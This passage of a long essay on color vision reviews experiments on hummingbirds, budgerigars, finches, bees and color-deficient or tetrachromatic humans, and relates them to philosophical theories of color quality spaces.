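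The result also describes a population rather than individual birds. Between 198 and 281 birds visited the area in a season, but nobody knows how many took part in each experiment, or whether any single bird could make all 13 discriminations. Rosenthal's quality spaces belong to individuals, so for his purposes the study lists distinctions that some hummingbirds can make.

It is also uncertain whether broad-tailed hummingbirds have the ultraviolet cone's pigment. A search of the genome of another species, Anna's hummingbird, did not find the gene for it, although researchers had found the gene in three tropical hummingbirds. Some genes are hard to sequence, so the search may have missed it. If broad-tailed hummingbirds lack the pigment, they must detect ultraviolet in some other way, perhaps with another pigment behind different filters. They would still have told the lights apart, but the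 positions of the lights in the tetrahedron would be wrong.

The researchers also estimated how common nonspectral colors are in nature. Using measurements of the light reflected by 965 patches of plumage and 2,350 plant samples, they calculated how each would affect a hummingbird's cones. About 30% of the plumage colors and 35% of the plant colors counted as nonspectral, compared with 7% and 19% for human cones. The magenta throat of the male broad-tailed hummingbird is probably one of these colors for the females that watch his courtship dives. Purples were much more common in plants than in plumage, perhaps because birds cannot put anthocyanins, the pigments behind many purple flowers, into their feathers. The percentages depend on the ranking rule, which also counts nearly grey colors, so they are better for comparing birds with people than for measuring how many vivid colors people miss.

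### Color matching in budgerigars

Goldsmith and Butler tested whether budgerigars could tell apart lights that should have matched. A perched bird saw two small windows. One showed a single wavelength that the bird had learned to associate with seed, and the other usually showed a mixture of two wavelengths. If the bird flew to the correct window, it could eat for three seconds. The researchers randomly varied the intensity of the rewarded light so that the bird could not rely on brightness.

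First they confirmed that the birds could tell a light from the same light with ultraviolet added. Birds trained on a yellow light of 590 nanometers chose correctly 96% of the time when the alternative was the same light with 10% ultraviolet. With a blue light of 440 nanometers, the figure was 89%.

Next they looked for mixtures that the birds would confuse with a single wavelength. They chose parts of the spectrum where, thanks to the oil droplets, only two cone types should respond. There, two lights should have the same hue whenever they stimulate the two cone types in the same ratio. Suppose a yellow light makes the green cones absorb 20% of the photons that reach them and the red cones 80%, a ratio of 1 to 4. A greenish light gives 60% and 90%, and a reddish light gives 5% and 40%. (These numbers are for illustration only.) If the mixture contains q photons of the reddish light for each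 photon of the greenish one, the hues match when

(0.60 + 0.05q) / (0.90 + 0.40q) = 1/4

The solution is q = 7.5, so the reddish light should make up 7.5 of every 8.5 photons, or 88%. Goldsmith and Butler did the same calculation with the absorption of the real pigments, droplets and filters, then compared the result with the mixture the birds found hardest to distinguish.

| Rewarded light | Mixture | Cones involved | Hardest mixture | Correct choices there |
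|---|---|---|---|---|
| 590 nm | 563 and 639 nm | Green and red | 90% at 639 nm | 71% |
| 502 nm | 461 and 520 nm | Blue and green | 30% at 461 nm | About 80% |
| 420 nm | Ultraviolet and 440 nm | Ultraviolet and blue | 85–90% at 440 nm | 59% |

For the yellow light, the calculated match was 91.5% at 639 nanometers, very close to the measured one. The other calculations depend more on the density of the oil droplets, which is not known exactly, but the results fit plausible densities. At all three matches, the birds' performance reached a local minimum but did not fail completely. Near the yellow match, the rewarded light stimulated the double cones about two and a half times as much as the mixture did, and Goldsmith and Butler think the birds relied on this difference in brightness when they could no longer use hue. The middle match was the least distinct, which they attribute to a further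 comparison between the green and red cones. But in the violet, where double cones respond weakly, three birds did no better than chance at the match.

Matching experiments give stronger evidence about the dimensions of color vision than a count of cones does, because some cones, such as the double cones, may contribute nothing to color vision. When birds can tell the lights apart regardless of intensity, they must be using at least two signals in that region of the spectrum, since one signal cannot separate wavelength from intensity. Their failure to tell the lights apart at the match suggests that they use no more than two. The position of the match also helps identify the cones responsible.

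The matches imply that budgerigars compare signals from ultraviolet and blue cones, from blue and green cones, and from green and red cones. Goldsmith and Butler infer at least three *opponent processes*, in which nerve cells respond to the difference between cone signals. Three independent comparisons give three chromatic dimensions. Other birds may differ. When Palacios and Varela ran a similar test on pigeons in the violet part of the spectrum, the birds could not tell the single wavelength from any of the mixtures. Goldsmith and Butler think this is because only one of the pigeon's cone types responds much to violet light.

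A complete test would show that four lights are necessary and sufficient to match every color a bird can see, including white. Neumeyer came close to this with goldfish, but researchers have rarely attempted it with birds. The hummingbird study could not provide this test because, under its model, no single wavelength matches a mixture such as ultraviolet+green.

### Volume, categories and blends

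The hummingbird experiments tested colors on or near the edges of the tetrahedron and one of its faces, leaving most of the interior untested. Discrimination was better for colors farther apart along the ultraviolet+green edge but showed no clear trend along the ultraviolet+red edge, so results from one region may not hold in another. The missing results can't be inferred from plumage colors. *Visual signal evolution along complementary color axes in four bird lineages* reports that the plumage of one genus of pittas, which are brightly colored forest birds, covers 36% of the tetrahedron, while that of one genus of sandgrouse covers 0.35%, though sandgrouse may well see many colors that their plumage lacks.

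It is also unclear how birds group the colors they can tell apart. An animal with *categorical perception* sorts a continuous range of colors into categories, and distinguishes two colors more easily if they lie on opposite sides of a category boundary than if they are equally far apart within one category. Zipple, Caves and colleagues tested female zebra finches for this in *Categorical colour perception occurs in both signalling and non-signalling colour ranges* (2019). They trained the birds to find seeds under discs whose halves were different colors. Each trial had two of these discs and four solid-colored ones, and a bird passed if it turned over both two-colored discs first. A bird that couldn't tell the two colors apart would see six identical discs and have a 1 in 15 chance of passing.

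Earlier experiments had found a category boundary in a series of eight colors from red to orange, the range of male zebra finches' beaks. In a series of seven colors from blue to green, 17 females had a boundary between the second and third. Their pass rate was 24 percentage points higher for the neighboring pair that crossed this boundary than for other neighboring pairs. Direct tests did not confirm a second apparent boundary between the fourth and fifth colors. The blue and green categories were also weaker than the red and orange ones, in that the birds were better at telling apart colors within them.

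Caves, Green and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Categorical Color Perception in Two Estrildid Finches*, tested the red and orange series on ten female Bengalese finches, a related species with no red or orange plumage, and found no boundary. Differences in hue and brightness between the two colors predicted how well the birds did. This result supports the idea that zebra finches' categories help them to judge beaks, although beaks would not explain the boundary between blue and green. The result also suggests that the method did not produce the zebra finches' boundary between red and orange. The researchers used the receptor-noise model to space the colors evenly, so an apparent boundary could be a place where the model underestimates a difference. But Bengalese finches probably have very similar eyes, and their results showed no jump on the same series.

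Evidence for color categories in other birds is mixed. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* describes pigeons that learned to match colors to samples and switched between samples at much the same hues even after the training colors changed, but it also cites recent work in which monkeys showed no shared categories. *Corvids optimize working memory by categorizing continuous stimuli* found that the colors two jackdaws reported from memory formed clusters, but cautions that the effects of how a display renders color can be hard to distinguish from categories in the bird. In Lingstädt, Apostel and Rose (2025), *Distribution of dominant wavelengths predicts jackdaw (Corvus monedula) color discrimination performance*, two jackdaws confused mainly colors with similar dominant wavelengths, so an uneven set of test colors can make birds appear to have color categories.

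The finch experiments used almost no ultraviolet light, so they covered a part of the color space that depends almost entirely on three cone types. Nobody has tested whether a bird groups ultraviolet+red with red, with ultraviolet, or with neither. For Rosenthal, a category boundary would be a place where a given physical change covers more just-noticeable differences than it does elsewhere, so anyone mapping a bird's qualities would have to measure where these boundaries are and could not derive them from the cones.

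Stoddard and colleagues ask whether ultraviolet+green looks to a bird like a mixture of two colors, as two notes played together on a violin remain audible as two, or like a single new color unlike either component. They conclude that nobody can say. Human vision has examples of both. Purple looks both reddish and bluish, while a pure yellow, which stimulates the green and red cones together, looks neither reddish nor greenish. Knowing which cones a light stimulates is therefore not enough to tell whether its color looks like a mixture.

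An experimenter could train a bird on ultraviolet+green and then see whether it also responds to ultraviolet alone and to green alone. If it did, the mixture would lie between the two in the bird's quality space. But that would not show that the mixture looks like a blend to the bird, since yellow lies between red and green on the human hue circle and does not look like a blend of them. Clark's test with the greenish chips identifies a pure hue by asking people which chip looks unmixed, and it is hard to see how to ask a bird that question.

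## Bees, ultraviolet and the color hexagon

A bird's color space may include colors with no human counterpart because it has one more dimension than ours. A bee's color space has the same number of dimensions as ours, which makes it a harder case for quality-space theory. If a color is defined only by its position in the color space, bees might see the same colors as people, but in response to different light.

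### Three receptors, one of them for ultraviolet

The bee's receptors peak at 344, 436 and 544 nanometers. These peaks are more evenly spaced than those of human cones, with gaps of 92 and 108 nanometers compared with 100 and 35. The bee's blue receptor peaks at almost the same wavelength as the human short-wavelength cone, so the bee's range extends further into the ultraviolet than ours but excludes most of the red.

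A bee's eye consists of thousands of small units, each with its own lens and nine receptor cells. Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues report that every unit has six green receptors, but only about 44% of the units have both an ultraviolet and a blue one. Another 46% have two ultraviolet receptors and no blue, and 10% have two blue and no ultraviolet. The type of the ninth cell is uncertain. More than half of the units lack one of the three receptor types, so the bee has to combine signals from neighboring units to see color.

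Daumer's mixing experiments are the main behavioral evidence that bees use all three signals. He looked for pairs of lights, such as 360 and 490 nanometers, that bees would confuse with white when he mixed them. The white had to include ultraviolet, since white without it looks colored to a bee. He also showed that a mixture of ultraviolet and green, the two ends of the bee's spectrum, looks to bees like a distinct color, called *bee purple*. If bees had only two receptor types, that mixture would have matched some single wavelength in between. Von Helversen later measured how sensitive bees are to each wavelength and found three peaks, in the ultraviolet, blue and green. In 1997, Brandt and Vorobyev reanalyzed his measurements and found that two comparisons between receptor signals were enough to explain them.

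### Building the hexagon

Chittka (1992), in *The colour hexagon*, wanted a map of color that would work for any insect with three known receptor types, including the many whose brains nobody had studied. He started from the signal that a receptor sends to the brain. Let P be the number of photons a receptor absorbs from a flower, divided by the number it absorbs from the background. The receptor's *excitation* is

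E = P/(P + 1)

The background has P = 1 and gives E = 0.5, because Chittka assumes that each receptor adjusts until the background produces half its maximum response. A flower that gives the receptor four times as many photons as the background raises E to 0.8, and one that gives it a quarter as many lowers E to 0.2. E approaches 1 as the flower gets brighter but never reaches it.

Next, draw three arrows from one point, at angles of 120 degrees to each other. The arrow for blue points straight up, the one for ultraviolet down to the left, and the one for green down to the right. Each arrow is as long as its receptor's excitation. An arrow of length 1 for blue ends at (0, 1), one for ultraviolet at (−√3/2, −1/2) and one for green at (√3/2, −1/2). Adding the three arrows together gives the position of the color:

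x = (√3/2)(E_G − E_UV)

y = E_B − ½(E_UV + E_G)

Since no arrow can be longer than 1, every color falls inside a regular hexagon. Three of its corners represent a full response in one receptor type and none in the other two. The corners between them represent a full response in two types and none in the third. Equal excitations in all three types cancel out and put the color at the center.

Two flowers can look the same yellow to people even though one absorbs ultraviolet and the other reflects it. The excitations (E_UV, E_B, E_G) they produce in a bee's receptors might be (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) for the first and (0.8, 0.5, 0.8) for the second.

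| Flower | x | y | Distance from the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbs ultraviolet | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Reflects ultraviolet | 0 | −0.30 | 0.30 |

The distance between the two flowers' colors is √(0.52² + 0.30²), or 0.60, in a hexagon whose corners are 1 unit from the center. This equals the difference in E_UV because a change in one receptor's signal moves the color an equal distance along that receptor's arrow. For this difference, the second flower must send the ultraviolet receptors 16 times as many photons as the first.

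The flower that absorbs ultraviolet lies halfway between the green and blue-green corners. The flower that reflects it lies toward the corner for ultraviolet and green together, so it is a pale bee purple. Reflecting ultraviolet moves this flower closer to the neutral center, so in the hexagon it stands out less from a grey background than the first flower does.

### What the hexagon leaves out

Adding the same amount to all three excitations changes neither x nor y, so a color's position in the hexagon depends only on the differences between the signals. The hexagon has no brightness dimension, and black, grey and white all lie at its center. Intensity still affects a color's position, because E levels off as light gets stronger. The table shows the flower that absorbs ultraviolet as its light gets weaker or stronger against a constant background.

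| Light from the flower | E_UV | E_B | E_G | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| 1/10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.23 | −0.06 |
| Original | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 10 times | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 100 times | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Very dim and very bright versions of the flower both approach the neutral center. The sign of y also changes, so the hue shifts from the green side toward blue-green. People also see hues shift with intensity, and according to Chittka, Backhaus had confirmed the effect in bees. A map based on each receptor's share of the photons, like the tetrahedron for birds, would put all five versions at the same point.

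Chittka also proved that the hexagon contains all the information that color-opponent mechanisms in the brain could extract from the receptors. These mechanisms add some receptor signals and subtract others, with weights that sum to zero so that equal signals cancel. Any two different mechanisms of this kind together separate all the colors that the hexagon separates, but they stretch some regions and squeeze others. Chittka wrote that finding true perceptual distances requires the actual weights and the rule by which the animal combines the two mechanisms' outputs.

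Chittka, Beier and colleagues (1992), in *Opponent colour coding is a universal strategy to evaluate the photoreceptor inputs*, estimated such weights from the behavior of several bees and wasps. If two flowers differ by 0.6 in the excitation of just one receptor, the hexagon gives the same distance between them whichever receptor it is. Under the researchers' best estimates of the weights and the city-block rule they used, the distance depends on which receptor differs.

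| Signal that differs by 0.6 | Hexagon | Honeybee worker | Stingless bee at food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraviolet | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blue | 0.60 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Green | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Only the ratios within a column are meaningful. For the honeybee, a difference in the green signal counts less than half as much as the same difference in the ultraviolet signal. These weights are uncertain because many other combinations fitted the insects' choices almost as well.

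### How well hexagon distances predict choices

Chittka tested the hexagon on honeybees, a stingless bee and a solitary bee. For each species, he calculated the hexagon distance between lights whose wavelengths differed by 10 nanometers and compared it with how well the insects had told wavelengths apart in earlier experiments. The hexagon correctly predicted where in the spectrum each species discriminated best and worst, but it was less accurate about how well they discriminated, especially for honeybees.

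In the larger comparison by Chittka and colleagues, insects learned one colored disc, usually at their nest entrance, and then chose among several others. The researchers ranked the other colors by how often the insects chose them, and compared this ranking with those predicted by 1,007 possible ways of combining receptor signals. Two mechanisms that subtract receptor signals gave the best match in nine of ten data sets. For stingless bees at the hive, adding a brightness mechanism did slightly better, but not significantly. The evidence was weak for one digger wasp, with only 298 choices and receptor measurements borrowed from a bee. For the other insects, the result supports a two-dimensional color space without brightness. It is weaker evidence about distances in that space, because a ranking does not record how much more alike one pair of colors is than another.

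Researchers have since treated a fixed hexagon distance as the threshold for telling colors apart. *Learning modifies attention during bumblebee visual search* puts it at 0.1, above which bees need no special training to distinguish colors. *Crab Spider Lures Prey In Flowerless Neighborhoods* gives about 70% correct choices at that distance. The two yellow flowers, 0.60 apart, are far above this threshold. But the distance at which bees succeed depends on their training, as Dyer and Neumeyer's experiments with star and square patterns showed. *Changing How Biologists View Flowers* therefore fits separate curves relating hexagon distance to accuracy for different training and viewing conditions. Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues are wary of the smallest thresholds because a bee punished with quinine may learn to use another cue, such as a small difference in the green receptor's signal.

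The hexagon fails most clearly with strong contrasts. Suppose, for illustration, that a bee's eye has adjusted to a leaf that reflects 5% of ultraviolet and blue light and 15% of green, and the bee sees a white petal that reflects 80% of all three. The petal gives P values of 16, 16 and 5.3, which become excitations of 0.94, 0.94 and 0.84. The receptors are all close to their maximum, so the petal lies only 0.10 from the leaf, about the supposed threshold, even though its P value is three times as high for ultraviolet as for green. A model that takes logarithms, as the receptor-noise model does, preserves that threefold ratio however bright the petal is.

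Vorobyev, Hempel de Ibarra and Brandt (1999) tested the prediction in *Do "White" and "Green" Look the Same to a Bee?* and found that bees do detect white objects that reflect ultraviolet on a green background. Chittka replied the same year, in *Bees, White Flowers, and the Color Hexagon: A Reassessment? No, Not Yet*, that this did not call for a change to the hexagon. The bees could have detected the objects by brightness rather than color. But in other experiments, reviewed by Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues, bees found strongly contrasting blue and green targets more easily than the hexagon implied, and the green receptor's brightness signal did not explain this. The hexagon also failed to reproduce von Helversen's sensitivity curve.

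Backhaus's model, which uses weights from the 1987 scaling experiment and city-block distances, reproduced that curve. But it levels off like the hexagon, so it too underestimated how well the bees did with strong contrasts. Chittka and Kevan (2005), in *Flower colour as advertisement*, object that its weights come from a small blue-green region of color space. They add that one of the two kinds of nerve cell it requires, which would respond to blue and be inhibited by ultraviolet and green, had never been found in the form the model needs. The hexagon, which *Green flowers need yellow to get noticed in a green world* calls the most widely used model for bees, remains in wide use partly because it needs no such data. *Flower Color Evolution and the Evidence of Pollinator-Mediated Selection* points out that its users commonly go further than Chittka did and apply the receptors of a honeybee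 or bumblebee to species with receptors of their own.

### Whether a bee's colors could be ours

The hexagon makes it easy to imagine that bees see human colors, because if bee and human receptor types are matched in order of wavelength, each region of the bee's color space corresponds to a region of human color space.

| Receptor types that respond most | Light for a bee | Human color in the same place |
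|---|---|---|
| Short | Ultraviolet | Blue or violet |
| Short and middle | Ultraviolet and blue | Blue-green |
| Middle | Blue | Green |
| Middle and long | Blue and green | Yellow |
| Long | Green | Red |
| Long and short | Ultraviolet and green | Purple |

On this match, a bee looking at the two yellow flowers would see an orange one and a dull purple one. Ultraviolet would look blue or violet. If structure alone determines qualities, as Clark holds, and the two spaces have the same structure, then the bee does see these colors.

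However, nothing in the structure favors this match over others. A regular hexagon can be rotated or flipped onto itself in twelve ways without changing any distances, and these can move the ultraviolet corner to any of the six corners. Matching by order of wavelength selects one of the twelve, but wavelength is a fact about stimuli, and Clark's finished definitions leave out such facts. They also leave out the fact that purple and bee purple are both nonspectral, since a description of how the colors resemble one another does not mention which lights cause them.

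A structuralist can answer that real color spaces are lopsided. For people, the most saturated yellow is much lighter than the most saturated blue, so swapping the two would change the pattern. But this difference depends on brightness, which bees mostly ignore when they choose by color. Human color space is a solid with a column of greys from black to white, while the bee's is a flat map with one neutral point. That point cannot be our middle grey, because it doesn't lie between a lighter and a darker grey. It cannot be our black or white for similar reasons.

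Bees do register brightness in other circumstances. Hempel de Ibarra, Langridge and Vorobyev (*More than colour attraction*, 2015) explain that bees see a target's color only if it fills at least 13 to 15 degrees of their view, but can detect a target as small as about 5 degrees with the green receptor alone. A bee can therefore detect a flower one centimeter wide from about 11 centimeters away, but has to come within about 4 centimeters to see its color. On Rosenthal's method, which counts a difference the animal notices in any task, the bee's visual qualities might therefore include brightness. That would still not give the bee the human color solid, in which every hue comes in lighter and darker versions that people compare at a glance.

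If city-block distance suits the bee's colors and straight-line distance suits ours, there is a further problem in matching the two spaces. With straight-line distance, exactly one color, at (1, 1), is halfway between colors at (0, 0) and (2, 2). With city-block distance, those two colors are 4 apart, and the colors at (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) are each 2 from both. No mapping between the two spaces can preserve all the distances, because a single halfway color would have to correspond to several. Clark's orange is the color midway between red and yellow, and in a city-block space that description might fit a range of colors.

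The evidence for the city-block rule is thin, so this difference may disappear with better data. The difference in brightness is better supported. Either one would mean that the bee's space has a different shape from ours, and a strict structuralist should then conclude that bees have none of our colors, even though they have the same number of chromatic dimensions. A looser structuralist could require only that the hues have the same order around the neutral center. The spaces would then match, but in so many ways that ultraviolet could equally well correspond to our violet, red or green.

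Rosenthal's approach avoids this trouble by tying each quality to its perceptual role, so the bee's quality for ultraviolet is not our violet. The same reasoning applies to colors that bees and humans might seem to share. Light at 436 nanometers strongly affects both the bee's blue receptor and our short-wavelength cone, but when ultraviolet is added, bees see a change that people don't. The two qualities separate different sets of lights, so strictly they have different roles.

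This reading is too strict, however. If any difference in the lights that a quality separates made it a different quality, two people might share no colors at all, since people's cones differ slightly and people with normal color vision disagree about which chip is pure green. Rosenthal could instead describe roles more broadly, for example as detecting the short end of whatever range the animal sees. Ultraviolet would then have the same role for a bee as violet has for us, and his theory would support the match by wavelength that it was supposed to rule out. He could also say that roles can be more or less alike. A bee's blue would then be closer to a human blue than a bee's ultraviolet is to any human color, and the question of whether the two blues are the same would have no yes-or-no answer.

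Whether ultraviolet looks to a bee the way violet looks to us therefore depends on the theory of qualities, and better experiments on bees would settle the question only on some theories. If qualities depend on exact distances, measurements could show that no bee color matches a human one. If they depend on the order of hues alone, there is no fact about which human color ultraviolet matches. If they depend on perceptual role, the answer is no on a narrow description of the role and yes on a broad one. If a color has a character of its own, beyond its place and its role, there may be a definite answer that no test of a bee's choices could reveal. Experiments have shown that ultraviolet and violet look different to a bee, which can distinguish lights as little as 4.5 nanometers apart near 400 nanometers, on the border between violet and ultraviolet.

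## People with two or four kinds of color signal

Some people have two types of cone instead of the usual three, and some women have four. Researchers can test which colors these people can tell apart and also ask them what they see. They can't ask a bee what ultraviolet looks like, and no other species allows this kind of comparison between color spaces with different numbers of dimensions. People's answers still need interpreting, because someone who sees fewer colors learned the word "red" from people who see more.

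### Losing a type of cone

Human cones come in short-, middle- and long-wavelength types (S, M and L). A *dichromat* has only two of them. Broackes (2009), in *What do the colour-blind see?*, gives these figures for the three forms of dichromacy.

| Form | Missing cones | Share of men | Wavelength that looks colorless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protanopia | L | 1.0% | 490–495 nm |
| Deuteranopia | M | 1.1% | 495–505 nm |
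| Tritanopia | S | 0.002% | 568–570 nm |

Suppose one light makes the S, M and L cones absorb 10, 50 and 40 photons, and another makes them absorb 10, 50 and 90. A person with all three types sees two colors. A protanope has no L cones, so the remaining cones absorb 10 and 50 photons from both lights, and the lights look the same. Because this is true of any lights that differ only in their effect on L cones, the three-dimensional color solid collapses to a flat sheet, with one dimension for brightness and only one for chromatic differences.

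The relative signals of three cone types fill a triangle, just as a bird's four fill a tetrahedron. The two lights in the example have relative signals of (0.10, 0.50, 0.40) and (0.07, 0.33, 0.60). In both, the M signal is five times the S signal, and all lights with that ratio lie on a straight line through the L corner, called a *confusion line*. A protanope will confuse any two lights on this line once their brightness is suitably adjusted. All of a protanope's confusion lines meet at the L corner, and a deuteranope's meet at the M corner.

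In 1935 Pitt looked for lights that dichromats confuse. For the deuteranopes he tested, a blue-green light of 494 nanometers matched a purple made from equal units of red light (650 nanometers) and blue light (460 nanometers). Anyone with three working cone types could tell the two apart.

The usual test for dichromacy is the anomaloscope, which Wilibald Nagel perfected around 1907. The person compares a yellow light of 589 nanometers with a mixture of red (671) and green (535). Most people accept only a narrow range of mixtures as a match, but a protanope or deuteranope accepts almost any mixture if the brightness is right, because S cones hardly respond to these wavelengths and only one other type of cone remains.

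### Whether dichromats see only yellow and blue

A confusion line groups lights that look the same to a dichromat, but it doesn't establish how they look. On the standard view, which most simulations of color blindness follow, protanopes and deuteranopes see only a yellow like that of 575-nanometer light, a blue like that of 470-nanometer light, and paler versions of each down to grey. This view holds that the visual system has one process for red against green and another for yellow against blue, and that the red-green process needs both L and M cones. Some dichromats describe their own vision in a way that fits this view. In 1778 a man named Scott wrote that he knew yellows and most blues perfectly well but did not know any green in the world.

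Other people with two kinds of color signal describe richer color experiences. The chemist John Dalton, who was probably a deuteranope, wrote in 1798 that ale and strong tea looked green to him and that green table cloth looked a dull brownish red. He confused the colors that other people call brown and green, but he described two different experiences. By candlelight he also saw some red in pink things.

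Nagel was a deuteranope himself, and his evidence is harder to dismiss. When a patch of light was at least 10 degrees wide, compared with about 2 degrees in the anomaloscope, he could never find a green or brown that matched a vivid red. He later tested 30 dichromats, and all of them reliably recognized red in large patches. After he wore red filters for half an hour, red objects looked brown, yellow, grey or blue to him for about a minute. He wrote that this was how dichromats were supposed to see the world, and that he had never seen it that way before.

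Dorothea Jameson and Leo Hurvich, who defended the standard view, tested three protanopes in 1978 with 15 small colored caps. Two of them arranged the caps in the confused order typical of protanopes, then named the colors as accurately as a person with normal vision. Jameson and Hurvich thought the two men were inferring the names from brightness, by a rule such as "if dark, then red". Broackes objects that many greens are darker than many reds, and that the two men correctly named the one cap that broke the rule.

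Accurate naming would not show that red things look red to a dichromat, since people can learn to apply a word using any reliable cue. Nagel's failure to find a match is better evidence. With only two signals, some green or brown of the right brightness would have matched the red for him, so he must have had a third source of information when he looked at large patches. Rods, the receptors for dim light, might contribute, and so might the yellow pigment that covers the center of the retina, since a cone behind the pigment responds to a slightly different range of wavelengths from a cone of the same type further out. Broackes thinks that dichromats may also gather information over time, by moving their eyes and seeing the same surface under different lights.

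He compares them with people who watched Edwin Land's demonstrations in the 1950s. Land projected two black-and-white photographs of one scene on top of each other, one in orange light and one in yellow-green light. The projectors could produce only mixtures of those two lights, yet viewers reported nearly every kind of color, including blue and white. The range of lights in a scene therefore does not limit the range of colors people see in it. But Land's viewers had three cone types and a lifetime of seeing red and green, so the demonstrations cannot show that a dichromat's visual system could do the same.

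The confusion lines do not settle the matter, because Pitt measured them with small, fairly dim patches of light. His diagrams include dozens of paints, but he calculated which ones dichromats would confuse without testing any dichromats on the paints. According to *"Red-Green" or "Brown-Green" Dichromats?*, the label "red-green" is fully accurate only for isolated lights, which people rarely see in daily life.

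The number of dimensions in a dichromat's color space therefore depends on the task, as it did for bees. By Rosenthal's rule that success in any test counts, Nagel's color space was not flat. But this doesn't show whether the extra quality he detected in large patches was the red that other people see.

### Color blindness in one eye

A person with one color-blind eye and one normal eye might be able to show which colors a color-blind eye sees. In *Red-green blindness confined to one eye*, MacLeod and Lennie (1976) describe the usual method. The person looks at a test light with the color-blind eye, then uses the normal eye to find a light that looks the same. If a green light seen with the color-blind eye matches a yellow light seen with the normal eye, the green light looks yellow to the color-blind eye. Such cases are rare, and their results do not agree.

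| Researchers | Condition of the affected eye | Colors the person saw with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hippel (1880–81) | Red-green blindness | Slightly orange yellow (589 nm) and violet-blue (450–460 nm) |
| Holmgren (1881), same man | Red-green blindness | Greenish yellow and indigo-violet |
| Sloan and Wollach (1947–48) | Deuteranopia | Yellow (584 nm) and blue (452 nm) |
| Graham and Hsia (around 1960) | No known inherited type | Yellow and blue |
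| MacLeod and Lennie (1976) | Deuteranopia | Reddish yellow (610 nm) and greenish blue (473–474 nm) |
| Alpern, Kitahara and Krantz (1983) | Tritanopia after an eye disease | Red, orange, yellow and blue, but no green |

The figures of 470 and 575 nanometers come from a review that Deane Judd published in 1948. Judd treated ten reports as evidence for the standard view, with a few small exceptions. Broackes read the original reports and found that several contradicted it. Hippel's subject, for example, named 30 strongly colored samples with his color-blind eye. He used "red", "green", "yellow" and "blue" mostly correctly and never called a green sample red or a red one green, though he made serious mistakes, such as calling orange samples yellow. He had learned these words with a normal eye, so some things probably looked red or green to him through the color-blind one.

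Sloan and Wollach tested only muted blues, yellows, blue-greens and purples, under a dim lamp. They were trying to find out which yellow and which blue their subject saw, and never checked whether he saw any other color.

MacLeod and Lennie's subject seemed to see only two main hues, but they were not pure yellow and pure blue. The light nearest to neutral looked slightly greenish through his color-blind eye. On a chart of normal colors, the colors he saw fell on an arc that bent toward green, not on the straight line through white that the standard view predicts. Alpern and colleagues also found a curve, and their subject's hues changed with brightness. But this subject had lost his S cone signal through disease only two years earlier, so his case may reveal little about people who never had one.

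Even a perfect match would show only what that person sees with that eye. Broackes points out that a normal eye may affect how the brain develops, perhaps by reducing the difference between what the two eyes see. Signals from the color-blind eye might then reach parts of the brain that learned to represent red and green from the other eye. Someone with two dichromatic eyes might never develop those parts.

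Quality-space theory gives a further reason for doubt. A person with one normal eye has a full color space, in which the yellow seen through the dichromatic eye lies between redder and greener yellows. If the standard view is right, a person with two dichromatic eyes has no such neighbors for yellow. Clark and Rosenthal both hold that a quality's relations to other qualities determine which quality it is, so on either account an ordinary dichromat's yellow would differ from the yellow that people with one dichromatic eye report. Some philosophers hold that dichromats see none of the colors that other people see, not even yellow and blue. A structuralist who rejects this could say that the dichromat's space is a slice of the normal one and that qualities in a slice stay the same, but then their place among the other colors would no longer determine which qualities they are.

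### How a woman can have four types of cone

About 6% of men have *anomalous trichromacy*, a milder form of color blindness. They have three types of cone, but one responds to an unusual range of wavelengths. In *deuteranomaly*, the most common form, a pigment much closer to the L pigment replaces the M pigment. The genes for the M and L pigments sit next to each other on the X chromosome and are very similar. When an egg cell forms, they sometimes line up wrongly and exchange pieces, which can create a hybrid gene and a pigment with a sensitivity between those of the two normal ones.

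Deuteranomalous men can also see differences that other people cannot. In *Multidimensional scaling reveals a color dimension unique to 'color-deficient' observers*, Bosten, Robinson and colleagues (2005) found that many of these men could easily tell apart pairs of colored samples that are nearly metamers for normal vision. Like bees, they have as many receptor types as most people but in different places along the spectrum, and their metamers are different.

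A man has one X chromosome and a woman has two. In each of a woman's cells, one of them switches off at random early in development. If one chromosome carries the normal M and L genes and the other carries a hybrid, some of her cones will contain the hybrid pigment and others the normal ones. Together with her S cones, that gives her four types of cone. About 12% of women carry a gene for anomalous trichromacy. In 1948 de Vries suggested that such women should have an extra dimension of color vision.

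In most species of New World monkey, males are dichromats. About two thirds of females are trichromats, because their two X chromosomes carry different versions of the only X-linked pigment gene, which gives them a third cone type. Their brains have no special pathway for the extra cone. In the center of the retina, many nerve cells compare one cone with a mixture of the cones around it, so a new type of cone automatically produces a new comparison. The same wiring could work in women with four cone types, if the brain learns to keep the new signal separate.

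### One woman who passed every test

Jordan, Deeb and colleagues (2010), in *The dimensionality of color vision in carriers of anomalous trichromacy*, recruited 31 women whose children had anomalous trichromacy. Of these women, 24 carried deuteranomaly. Genes alone would not show whether the women had a fourth dimension of color vision, so the researchers tested them with lights that a trichromat should be unable to tell apart.

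They relied on simple algebra. A person mixes r units of red light and g units of green light to match an orange light. Above about 540 nanometers, S cones absorb almost no light, so they can be ignored. Each remaining cone type must absorb as many photons from the mixture as from the orange light, which gives one condition per type. The two unknowns are r and g.

| Cone types that respond | Conditions on r and g | Result |
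|---|---|---|
| One (protanope or deuteranope) | 1 | Many ratios match |
| Two (normal vision) | 2 | One ratio matches |
| Three (possible tetrachromat) | 3 | Usually no ratio matches |

On each trial a woman saw three 150-millisecond flashes. Two were orange (590 nanometers) and one was a mixture of red (670) and green (546), and she had to pick the mixture. The researchers used ten ratios of red to green and nine brightnesses of orange. They surrounded the light with flickering noise to hide any colored fringe at its edge.

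Eighteen carriers of deuteranomaly took this test. Seventeen of them had trouble around the ratio that normal vision matches, as did the 22 controls. The remaining woman, cDa29, made no errors in 270 trials. She was also faster than everyone else and did as well two months later. She had already rejected every match on the anomaloscope.

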